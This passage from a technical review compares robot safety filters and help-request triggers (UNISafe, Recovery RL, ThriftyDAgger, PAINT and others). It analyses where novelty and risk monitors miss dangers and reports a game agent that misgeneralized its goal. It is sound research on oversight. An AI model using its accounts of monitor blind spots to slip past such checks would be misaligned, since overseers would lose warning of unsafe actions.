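The score is the disagreement between networks described earlier, excluding the randomness each network predicts. Seo and colleagues calculate it with entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. They take the entropy of the pooled predictions and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks predict that a push will move a block by 10 cm and 12 cm on average. If both give a standard deviation of 1 cm, the score is 0.38. If both give 2 cm, the score is 0.12, because the 2 cm gap is smaller relative to the predicted spread. The variance of the two averages is the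 same in both cases.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past scores into a limit with a guaranteed error rate. For the block-plucking task described below, Seo and colleagues set aside 100 recorded trajectories. For each one, they found the score that 95 per cent of its steps stayed under. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 scores as the threshold. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the recordings, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that no more than 5 per cent of its steps exceed the threshold.

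They did not use each trajectory's highest score, because one noisy step could then push the threshold so high that unfamiliar transitions would fall below it. As a result, a familiar run of 100 steps may contain five alarms without violating the guarantee. A small calibration set also makes the achieved rate less certain. In a task with the block-stacking game Jenga, they had only 30 trajectories and aimed for 90 per cent. By their formula, the rate achieved with a particular set of 30 could easily lie anywhere between about 80 and 97 per cent.

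This guarantee limits false alarms about unfamiliarity but not misses, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions. It also holds only while the robot's behaviour resembles the recordings, and a filter that keeps replacing the robot's actions changes that behaviour. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this problem with a similar guarantee of their own.

UNISafe replaces the robot's proposed action if the transition itself scores above the threshold, or if V in the predicted next state is too low because an accident or an unfamiliar transition further on has become hard to avoid. The first condition is a reactive trigger that covers the state and the proposed action, and only the second is anticipatory. Because UNISafe combines the two, it is hard to tell from its results how much looking ahead contributes.

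### The car

Seo and colleagues first tested the system on the simulated car mentioned earlier, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. They knew which of the car's states were actually unsafe. In one version, the recordings were 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden zone, so the filter could detect danger only from unfamiliarity.

In this version, they compared several novelty scores by using each in the same reachability calculation. With a score that measured how common the latent state was in the recordings, the calculation correctly classified 99 per cent of the safe states but only 56 per cent of the unsafe ones. With the same kind of score for state and action together, it correctly classified 87 per cent of the unsafe states. UNISafe's disagreement score raised that to the 95 per cent reported earlier, but a few more safe states were misclassified. When the learned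 fallback policies drove the car themselves, they kept it safe in 64 per cent of runs with the state-only score, 77 per cent with the score for state and action, and 97 per cent with the disagreement score.

Raising the threshold did far more damage in this task than lowering it by the same amount, as the earlier figures showed. This is probably because V assumes the agent will take the best available action. If a high threshold lets through even one false prediction of a jump to safety, every state from which the agent can reach that jump will look safe. An engineer who is unsure which threshold to use in this task should choose the lower one.

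In another version, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the recordings included 50 random drives, some of which hit it. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with a filter that used only the labelled accidents. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing at the obstacle, UNISafe's fallback kept the car safe in 82 per cent of runs and the other filter's in 63 per cent. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starting positions, UNISafe had no advantage, with 97 per cent of runs safe compared with 98 per cent for the other filter.

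UNISafe's advantage also disappears as the recordings include more random drives. Balanced accuracy averages the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that a filter identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. With no random drives, the filter for known accidents scored 0.50 and UNISafe scored 0.84. With 50 random drives, they scored 0.84 and 0.93 respectively, and with 500, both scored 0.97. Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous therefore helps mostly when the recordings contain few examples of danger.

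That substitute can rule out safe actions. In the obstacle task, the car could avoid the obstacle by driving out of the image, which was harmless but completely unfamiliar. To keep the filter from forbidding this, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position from the simulator to switch off the penalty there. A real robot would not have that information and would have to treat leaving the image as a hazard.

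### Blocks and Jenga

The block-plucking task is closer to practical robotics. A simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues used a learned policy to propose actions and ran it with different filters from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
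| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with total disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe halved the failures of the unfiltered policy and raised its success rate, so most of the runs it saved did not end in a standstill. It replaced roughly 36 actions in an average run of 96 steps, while the filter for known failures replaced about 5. An automatic fallback can step in that often, but a human mentor could hardly answer 36 requests to get one block moved.

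The variant in the last row used the variance of the networks' predictions without subtracting the randomness they predicted. It had the fewest failures, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished and succeeded less often than the arm did with no filter. It would look like the best filter in the table if only failures were counted, which is a reason to be wary of any safety result that leaves out unfinished runs.

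UNISafe also helped when Seo and colleagues varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The robot failed in 52 per cent of runs without a filter, 49 per cent with the filter for known failures and 22 per cent with UNISafe. With a different policy, trained to imitate successful runs on the ordinary blocks, the filter for known failures raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent. A filter can increase failures when it intervenes late and its fallback relies on false predictions. UNISafe lowered this policy's failure rate to 15 per cent, but left 28 per cent of runs unfinished.

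The Jenga experiment used a real robot arm, with a world model trained on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed, with a filter in place. It collapsed in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 per cent with the filter for known failures. This is the largest difference in the study, but the replays included only failed attempts, so they don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player. Seo and colleagues also had a person play by remote control, and report that UNISafe allowed the careful tilting and pulling that the game requires, but they give no count of needless interventions.

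### What these experiments leave untested

The main comparisons leave out the obvious alternative to looking ahead, a filter that stops only when the current transition is unfamiliar. Such a filter would use UNISafe's first condition without the second. The car task compared different novelty scores, but it didn't test this kind of filter, because every score went through the same reachability calculation. The block-plucking results don't separate the actions that UNISafe replaced because they were unfamiliar from those it replaced because of what lay further ahead, and the first group might account for most of the benefit. The experiments do show that a filter that looks ahead works better if it treats unfamiliar transitions as failures.

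Another experiment comes closer to comparing a sum with a worst-moment rule. Seo and colleagues trained a policy on recorded data, subtracting half the uncertainty score from the reward at every step. The policy maximised total reward, so these penalties added up along the plan. It failed in 63 per cent of block-plucking runs, and in 95 per cent with the more varied blocks. Using UNISafe to filter the same policy's actions reduced these rates to 26 and 36 per cent. One plausible explanation is that enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a limit. However, the penalty shaped the policy during training, while the filter acted as the robot ran, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding up uncertainty rather than judging a plan by its worst moment.

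None of the experiments measures what happens when the robot calls a person. UNISafe normally responds to an alarm by substituting its own action, then lets the original policy continue. It halts only as a last resort, and Seo and colleagues recommend that the robot then request human help. In their demonstrations with the Jenga robot, uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter worked as usual after they changed the colour of the target block, but the robot halted after they changed the scene more drastically. These are individual demonstrations, with no reported rate of missed or unnecessary halts.

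They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar and safe state. If it starts in an unfamiliar state, or a disturbance pushes it into one, its fallback policy has not been trained for that situation.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between networks can't reveal an error they all share. Cao and Bansal also tested UNISafe on the slippery patch, and its score barely changed when the car sped up, staying below the threshold until the collision. The networks had been trained on the same recordings, in which the car always moved at its normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. The positions and steering commands on the patch were familiar, and only the result was new. A score computed from the state and action before the result is known can't detect this kind of change.

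Cao and Bansal's alternative is a filter that checks predictions after the fact. At every step, it compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one it gets from the actual camera image. The larger the recent errors, the wider the region it considers around the next prediction, and it uses the lowest V in that region. On the slippery patch, this gave a warning early enough for the car to steer away. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive. It has to observe an error before it becomes more cautious, so it would respond too late if the first wrong prediction were fatal. To reduce this risk, the filter begins each run with the widest region and narrows it as evidence comes in.

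They also had a simulated arm carry a globe to a shelf without knocking over a vase, and disturbed the world model by changing its time step or feeding it old images. UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter, but it often stalled and left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagree more readily in a task with so many possible movements and contacts, so UNISafe keeps driving the arm away from states it could have handled. The score was thus too low on the slippery patch and often too high beside the vase, so changing the threshold to help in one case would have made the other worse.

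When a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, UNISafe rescued many suddenly forceful throws because the action itself was unfamiliar. It did much worse when the camera images were ten steps old, because old images look familiar. With this delay, the best existing filter rescued only half as many failed attempts as Cao and Bansal's method.

### Calibrating on failures

A conformal threshold can limit misses instead of false alarms if examples of unsafe actions are available. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, build a filter with such a threshold for a simulated ball that rolls through a maze with a movable block. The filter uses a classifier trained on labelled outcomes, so it predicts failure rather than measuring novelty. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes and set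 the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most a 2 per cent chance of passing the filter.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many safe actions the filter refuses, and that number depended on which latent state the classifier used. With the world model's own latent state, the filter refused 30 per cent of safe actions. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training didn't help, as the filter still refused 32 per cent. With a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, it refused 16 per cent. All the filters let through about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

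To find the reason, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state classified both scenes in every pair the same way. The block was visible in the images, but the compression had discarded it. The filter could therefore avoid collisions only by rejecting pushes that might have been harmless. The filter with the separate encoder told the two scenes apart in 86 per cent of the pairs.

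The average miss rate also hid that, with the world model's latent state, the filter missed one of its two hazards much more often. It let through about 2 per cent of all unsafe actions but 15 per cent of those that were unsafe because of the block. With the separate encoder, the figure for the block was 3 per cent. A designer who looked only at the guarantee would not have known about this weakness.

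Without a filter, the ball reached 72 per cent of reachable goals. The filter on the world model's latent state reduced this to 39 per cent, while the filter with the separate encoder kept it at 72 per cent and still prevented most collisions. With the separate encoder, the ball touched the walls in 6 per cent of episodes, compared with 1 per cent or fewer for the stricter filters. Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment. They calibrated on random pushes, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the actions a planner chooses.

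### Planning for bad luck

UNISafe's score is designed to exclude expected randomness, and UNISafe doesn't plan for unlucky outcomes either. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may land properly or flip over, depending on its weight and on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't see. The networks may all predict that both outcomes are possible, so their disagreement is low even though the action is risky.

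The method collects, for each action, the next-state predictions that lie close to the world model's own. It then trains the robot against an imaginary opponent that always picks the worst prediction in the set. The size of the set is critical, and the method calibrates it with conformal prediction. It also excludes predictions that look unlike anything in the recordings, since the opponent could otherwise choose impossible events. In the paper's example, a car's steering sometimes reverses without warning. Turning right beside an obstacle is dangerous because the car may turn left into it. Driving straight past is safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing, but an opponent with too many predictions to choose from could make even that end in a crash.

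The resulting safety filter reduced the failure rate on a real robot arm from 44 to 13 per cent. The idea resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimism, but it takes the worst case over outcomes close to one learned model's predictions rather than over complete theories of the world. The robot can guard against a flipped egg only if the model has learned from the robot's recordings that eggs sometimes flip.

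## Predicting failure instead of novelty

In the corridor example, the novelty score did not distinguish a lift shaft from a storeroom, and it did not flag a narrow ledge in a cell the agent knew well. The agent can instead estimate its chance of failure directly and ask for help when that chance is high, whether or not it has visited the state before.

The estimate comes from a risk critic, which is trained to summarize what usually happens later as a single number for the present. An alarm based on that number can warn of failure in advance, without the agent having to simulate its plan step by step.

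Most of the robot experiments behind this view date from 2020 to 2024. Some of the policies were networks with only two hidden layers of 256 units, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons between different triggers under the same conditions are still useful.

### How a failure raises the risk of earlier states

A critic could learn by waiting until each run ends and then marking every state in it as part of a success or a failure. Temporal-difference learning instead moves the estimate for one step towards the estimate for the next, so the critic can learn from single recorded steps. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use this recursion:

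Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected Q(next state, next action)

Here c is 1 if state s violates a constraint (for example, if the robot is touching a wall) and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the run, so Q is 1 in a violating state. In every other state, Q is the average risk at the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability that the robot ever violates the constraint.

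Suppose a robot goes from a hall to a ramp and then to a ledge. From the ledge it falls half the time and otherwise reaches safe ground. Suppose also that γ is 0.8 and all estimates start at 0. Each round of training replaces every estimate with the right-hand side of the equation, calculated from the previous round's values.

| Round | Hall | Ramp | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
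| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The ledge gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 in the first round. The ramp gets 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 in the second, and the hall gets 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26 in the third. The robot has never fallen in the hall, but the hall now has an estimated risk because of where it leads. With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm would sound on the ramp.

If the robot always continues to the ledge, its true chance of falling is 0.5 in all three places. The discount makes the hall look safer than it is, which delays the alarm. With γ = 1, the estimate would be 0.5 everywhere and the alarm would sound in the hall. Raising γ can therefore give earlier warning, but it risks more false alarms. When Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, high risk estimates spread over so much of the map that the critic could hardly separate safe states from unsafe ones.

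If a violation is certain to happen in k steps, Q is γ^k, which limits how early the alarm can come. In one of the navigation tasks, γ was 0.8 and the threshold 0.3, so the alarm could come at most five steps before a certain violation. In a maze, with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the limit was two steps. The settings for the other tasks allow between three and eight steps, which is a short warning if a person has to take over.

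The critic also evaluates each state under the robot's current policy, whereas the safety value in UNISafe was based on the best available action. A state can therefore have a high Q only because the policy is poor, even if a skilled person could easily recover from it. This makes Q useful for deciding whether the robot needs help, but it doesn't locate the point of no return, because someone else might still be able to prevent the failure when Q is high.

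### Recovery RL

A critic of this kind needs examples of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them deliberately before the robot began learning its task. For navigation, they placed a simulated robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, an arm had to pull out a red block without toppling the blocks around it. They guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. They recorded 20,000 steps for this task, of which 363 contained a violation.

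They then trained a task policy only to earn reward and a recovery policy only to reduce the estimated risk. The recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above the threshold. Because the critic scores the proposed action along with the state, the switch can happen before the robot carries out a dangerous move. The system also trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher risk estimate, which makes it somewhat pessimistic.

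Because of the switching, the task policy may propose driving forward while the robot actually moves back. If the policy were trained on the action the robot took, it might never learn that its own proposal was useless. The training data therefore record the outcome as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

The critic keeps learning from the combined behaviour of both policies, so its estimates depend on how well the recovery policy works. If the recovery policy is good at steering away from walls, going near a wall is less risky, and Q falls. The same estimate would be too low for a robot without a recovery policy.

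Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks. Four of those methods used the same critic, but used its estimates to train a single policy to balance risk against reward. Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method. This ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare. A robot with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation halves that to 50.5. Still, the earlier methods generally had about as many successes as Recovery RL, with many more violations. The exception was the block task with a moving obstacle, in which Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best alternative.

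Since the critic was the same, these results suggest that risk estimates work better with a threshold and a separate fallback than as a penalty. UNISafe also outperformed a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty, but this is weaker evidence because the two methods differed in more ways.

The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The robot worked from camera images, and its critic learned from 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of them with violations. Over three runs of each method, Recovery RL did about three times as well as the better of two alternatives.

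Thananjeyan and colleagues also counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. They tried one version that learned its recovery actions directly and another that planned them with a world model.

| Task | Learned directly | Planned with a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Pulling out the block | 95% | 98% |
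| Pulling out the block, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the ordinary block task, nearly every accident came after the alarm. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the robot could call a person in tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn. But their count includes alarms that came too late for any fallback to work, so it does not show how many of these accidents a person could have prevented. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the recorded violations that remained after the threefold improvement. The researchers attribute these failures to the critic, which did not detect the danger.

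Performance fell sharply when the critic and recovery policy were not trained on examples of failure before the task began. It fell much less when they had this training but stopped learning once the task started. But the critic did not need many examples. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps worked well, and these would include only about 18 violations if violations were as common as in the full set.

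### Novelty and risk as separate gates

In ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al.), a robot learns by imitating a person and calls that person if either novelty or risk is too high. Its critic, Q, estimates the chance of success rather than the chance of a violation. Q is 1 in a goal state, and elsewhere it is γ times the value of Q at the next state and action. Risk is 1 − Q.

In these experiments γ was 0.9999. A goal 175 steps away, the time limit in one task, keeps 98 per cent of its value, so this critic accounts for outcomes much further ahead than the critics in Recovery RL. It also covers every reason for not finishing, but failing to finish a task is different from doing harm. This measure would class a ring stuck harmlessly against a post as risky, and a robot sure to reach its goal after knocking over a vase as safe. To protect the vase, the designer would have to count such runs as failures.

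The budget described earlier applies to each gate separately, so a budget of 1 per cent allows requests at up to about 2 per cent of steps. In the first simulated task, the novelty gate triggered requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and the risk gate at 0.79 per cent, or 1.94 per cent in total. Once the person has control, the robot takes over again only if its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk has fallen below the median of past values. This rule makes interventions fewer but longer.

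In that task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The robot began with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps with help available. Hoque and colleagues also tested versions with one gate removed, and a method in which a person watches the robot and decides when to intervene. The last column below excludes the initial demonstrations.

| Who or what triggers help | Success alone | Success with help | Requests in the 20 helped runs | Human actions during training |
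|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 73/100 | 20/20 | 27 | 4,153 |
| Novelty only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 30 | 936 |
| Risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 12 | 2,555 |
| The person | 57/100 | 20/20 | 23 | 1,705 |

Removing either gate reduced the robot's unaided success rate from 73 to 49 per cent. Hoque and colleagues conclude that both gates are critical, but the version with both gates received far more human instruction during training, which may explain some of its advantage.

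The runs with help are a better test of the triggers. The two versions with one gate succeeded equally often without help, but help raised the novelty-only version to 18 successes out of 20 and the risk-only version to just 12. The novelty gate also triggered more requests for help, 30 compared with 12. With only 20 runs each, the difference in success could be due to chance.

The order was similar on a harder task, stacking one block on another. The robot succeeded alone in 52 of 100 runs after training with both gates, 31 with only the novelty gate and 8 with only the risk gate. It succeeded in 56 when the person had chosen when to help during training. The ablations therefore support adding a risk critic to a novelty gate, but not replacing the gate with the critic. One plausible reason is that this robot learns by imitation. When it strays from the demonstrated path, it needs someone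 to show it what to do there, and a novelty gate triggers that help.

Hoque and colleagues then had a da Vinci robot lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. After training, their method succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without help, compared with 10 for the method in which the person decides and none for plain imitation. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 runs. They did not repeat the single-gate tests on the physical robot.

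Their user study had ten participants, who looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and needed 7.9 interventions, and participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the best competing automatic trigger, the averages were 5.1 tasks, 10.0 interventions and 20.9 pairs. LazyDAgger asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ from the person's. Hoque and colleagues argue that such a difference is a poor sign of danger, because a large one may be harmless when a gripper is moving through empty space but serious when it is closing on an object. The study did not include the single-gate versions, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the risk critic.

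### PAINT asks after the robot is stuck

Xie and colleagues train a classifier to recognise irreversible states. Their algorithm, PAINT, needs a person to label past states, but not all of them, because a run that becomes irreversible stays irreversible until the person steps in. The person can therefore label the middle state of a run first. If that state is reversible, the first irreversible state lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Repeating this on that half finds the first irreversible state in a run of 1,000 states with about ten labels. In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT needed 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states.

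This reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of accidents, because the robot still has to enter some irreversible states before the classifier can recognise them. Such accidents are acceptable if a peg falls off a table, but not if a patient dies.

PAINT changes the rewards to make the robot avoid these states. Any step into an irreversible state, and every step after it, earns slightly less than the lowest reward in the task. If the lowest reward is 0, the penalty is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the value of entering such a state is −0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10. Training assigns this value directly, and temporal-difference learning then lowers the value of actions that lead towards irreversible states. Xie and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, an action leading to a reversible state always has a higher value than one leading to an irreversible state.

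The robot's policy takes future states into account, but its request for help depends only on the present one. PAINT calls for a person when the classifier gives the present state less than a 50 per cent chance of being reversible. If the classifier is right, the call comes after the robot has already entered an irreversible state. Xie and colleagues call the robot proactive because it asks without anyone having to watch it. After asking, it may move at random until the person arrives, to collect more examples of irreversible states. Removing this step slowed learning in the maze.

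In simulated tests, the approach works well when a person can repair the damage. Over about 3 million training steps, a robot that moved a mug around a table needed 80 interventions and one that inserted a peg needed 124. Xie and colleagues report that earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. A runner that could flip onto its back reached its final performance after about 750 interventions, roughly the same as a version that had a true label for every step.

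The maze also shows how a classifier can make mistakes that don't hurt its score. By the end of training, PAINT labelled nearly everything except the path to the goal as irreversible, including areas the robot could have left. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it kept the robot from exploring irrelevant places. But these labels would cause false alarms for a robot that later needed to go to one of those places.

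### Familiar places with no room for error

Inserting a part into a narrow opening is dangerous even when the state is familiar. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, argue that ThriftyDAgger needs hundreds of collisions before it can estimate risk well. They instead estimate the danger from how people move. A person guiding a robot arm slows down where space is tight, so the demonstrations contain information about narrow places even if nothing collides.

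The method trains a network to predict the demonstrator's average speed in each state and how much that speed varies. Precision is 1 divided by the sum of the average speed and its standard deviation, so it is high where the demonstrator moves slowly and steadily. The risk is precision multiplied by the disagreement among several copies of the robot's policy. Suppose the disagreement is 0.10 on open ground, where precision is 1, and 0.02 in a narrow gap, where precision is 10. The risk is then 0.10 on open ground and 0.20 in the gap. With a threshold of 0.15, the robot asks for help only in the gap, even though the copies disagree less there.

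Oh and Matsubara first tested this on a simulated disc that had to pass through two narrow openings. During training, while it could ask for help, the disc succeeded in 52 per cent of runs when it asked at random, 73 per cent when it asked based only on disagreement, 78 per cent with ThriftyDAgger and 96 per cent with their method. The demonstrator was a program written to slow down near walls, which guaranteed that speed would be informative.

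The tests on a real arm are better evidence, because four people gave the demonstrations. In one task, they threaded a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. During training, the robot succeeded in 40 per cent of runs when it used only disagreement and in all of them when it also used precision. Adding precision also reduced the average number of interventions from 20 to 16, so more frequent help does not explain the higher success rate. When the arm had to reach for a shaft between obstacles, adding precision raised success from 41 to 100 per cent and reduced average interventions from 16.5 to 10.5.

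These results are not enough to judge how good ThriftyDAgger is. The real-robot tests did not include it, and in simulation Oh and Matsubara set the thresholds so that each method marked about 20 per cent of states as risky, whereas Hoque and colleagues used a budget of 1 per cent. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, warns that such results are very sensitive to calibration and thresholds.

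Their method also relies on careful demonstrators. Someone who hurries through a narrow gap would teach the robot that the gap is wide. And because the method multiplies the two quantities, the robot stops asking for help once the copies of the policy agree. Oh and Matsubara intend this for a well-trained robot, but the copies might agree on a movement that hits the wall.

### Failures missing from the data

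The main objection to risk critics is that they can predict only the kinds of failure represented in their training data. A critic trained on collisions with walls has not learned that a wet floor is dangerous. Because a neural network outputs a number for every input, the critic will still produce a risk estimate, which may be low, with no sign that the estimate is baseless. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If irreversible states first appear late in training, their classifier may label them reversible, and the robot will then go a long time without asking for help.

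Hoque and colleagues reply with the novelty gate. They trust the risk estimate only near the states on which the critic was trained, and everywhere else the gate calls for help regardless of risk. This is a good reply for unfamiliar states, and the block-stacking results show how badly a robot can do without the gate.

It fails when the state is familiar but the kind of failure is new. If an arm's motor overheats for the first time in a position the arm has held thousands of times, neither gate will open unless the robot measures the temperature. The slippery patch that caused UNISafe to fail was this kind of danger.

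The reply also gives up half of the original case for predicting failure, because a robot that calls for help when either gate opens will catch dangers in familiar places but still raise false alarms in harmless new ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) instead presents FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also widely spread. FIPER still predicted 91 per cent of failures, and it raised far fewer false alarms than a version in which either sign was enough. The paper recommends the either-or version when failures could injure people or break expensive equipment. But neither version would raise an alarm for a robot that moves confidently along a familiar ledge, because its observations are familiar and its actions are not widely spread.

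Other recent systems train directly on failed runs. *ReAP* (2026) uses one model to recognise danger in the current camera image and another to predict the risk of the actions the robot is about to take. Each training run is labelled only as a success or a failure. Every step of a successful run gets a target of 0, and in a failed run the target rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This fixed schedule replaces the recursion, and nobody has to mark when each failure began. But the schedule can be wrong. In a failed run of 101 steps, the 51st gets a target of 0.5 even if the robot made its first mistake at the 90th.

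*ACRO* (2026) keeps a critic but feeds its last eight values, rather than only the latest, into a simple statistical model that predicts whether the run will fail. It sets the alarm threshold so that about one in five successful runs would trigger an alarm. At that threshold, it detected 76 per cent of failures in one set of robot tasks and 85 per cent in another. If a robot succeeded in 80 of 100 runs, a 76 per cent detection rate would mean about 15 correct alarms and 16 false ones. After an alarm, the robot moves back along its own path to the recent state with the highest predicted value.

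Even a correct prediction helps only if the fallback improves the outcome. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested a learned critic on a language model that answered questions. The model scored 57 per cent when left alone and 54 per cent when the critic, set to its best threshold, could interrupt it. Interrupting equally often without the critic lowered the score about as much, so most of the drop came from the interruptions. Wrong answers were harmless here, and the model was right more often than not on its own, so the result is weak evidence of how often an alarm would be worthwhile before an irreversible error.

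*RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates an alarm together with the available interventions. It starts each intervention from the same saved robot state and estimates how likely it is to succeed in the time remaining, and the cost of finishing the task, including any later attempts. A state may be recoverable if a person can take over but unrecoverable if the robot can only brake. The point of no return, on this definition, depends on which interventions are available, so a risk critic trained only on the robot acting alone cannot locate it.

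## Whether the warning comes in time and stopping is safe

A reactive trigger can prevent an irreversible error only if something looks unfamiliar before the point of no return. Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a pit, a hazard it has never met. After an alarm, the brakes take one second to engage and then slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second. The vehicle travels 10 m before braking starts and another 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 20 m to stop. If the novelty score first rises 15 m from the pit, the alarm comes half a second too late. The vehicle has only 5 m left for braking and reaches the edge at about 7 m/s.

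If the brakes engaged at once, the vehicle would need only 10 m to stop, and the same alarm would come half a second early. The alarm would also be in time at a lower speed, since a vehicle at 8.2 m/s can stop within 15 m even with the one-second delay.

An anticipatory trigger would not necessarily do better. If the camera can't show the pit from more than 15 m away, a world model that relies on camera images can't predict it from farther away either. The trigger could treat all unseen road as unpredictable, but then it would raise an alarm on almost every road. It does better only if something visible earlier, such as a row of traffic cones, lets the model predict the danger.

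### Requests that came after the mistake

A danger can also be visible without affecting the novelty score. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent earns 10 points if it reaches a coin and nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent would jump over it and keep running. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

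Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor chose its next action. The mentor was a second agent trained on the test levels. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help, because agents that get more help generally collect more coins.

Five of the methods measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. One had the agent ask for help when its most probable action had a low probability. All five did about equally well, and better than the agent did without help. But the agent rarely asked when it passed the coin. It asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training, and by then it had usually made its mistake.

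Trinh and colleagues then tried a network that scores how unusual an observation is. Given the raw game image, it barely outperformed the five earlier methods, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. It did better when given the agent's internal representation of the image. With that version, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Trinh and colleagues write in their abstract that methods based on the agent's internal state lead to requests only after mistakes have occurred. This fits the five action-based methods but not the network.

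Asking at random worked about as well as the observation-based methods and much better than the action-based ones. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many of them come early in the level, before the agent has gone wrong. But random asking would be poor protection against a single fatal step, because an agent that asks on 20 per cent of steps would take that step without asking four times out of five.

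To see how much better a trigger could perform, the researchers trained two on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. With the trigger that received the game image, the agent asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the trigger that received the agent's internal representation, the agent asked less often when the coin was present (6.1 per cent of the time) than when it was absent (13.4 per cent). This second trigger had learned to activate near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both triggers led to better results than the mentor achieved alone.

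Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably leaves out the coin, since the agent could earn full reward in training while ignoring it. Similarly, the world model tested by Mootz and colleagues discarded the movable block. A novelty score computed from such a representation can't reveal that the coin has moved. Looking ahead would not help either, because a world model without the coin would predict a normal finish at the right-hand wall.

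This evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, and missing a coin only lowers the score. Some of the mistakes were probably also reversible, since asking for help at the wall still seems to have improved the score.

### What counts as an early alarm

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short series of movements. Several studies of failure monitors for learned robot policies report how early the alarms come, but they measure this differently.

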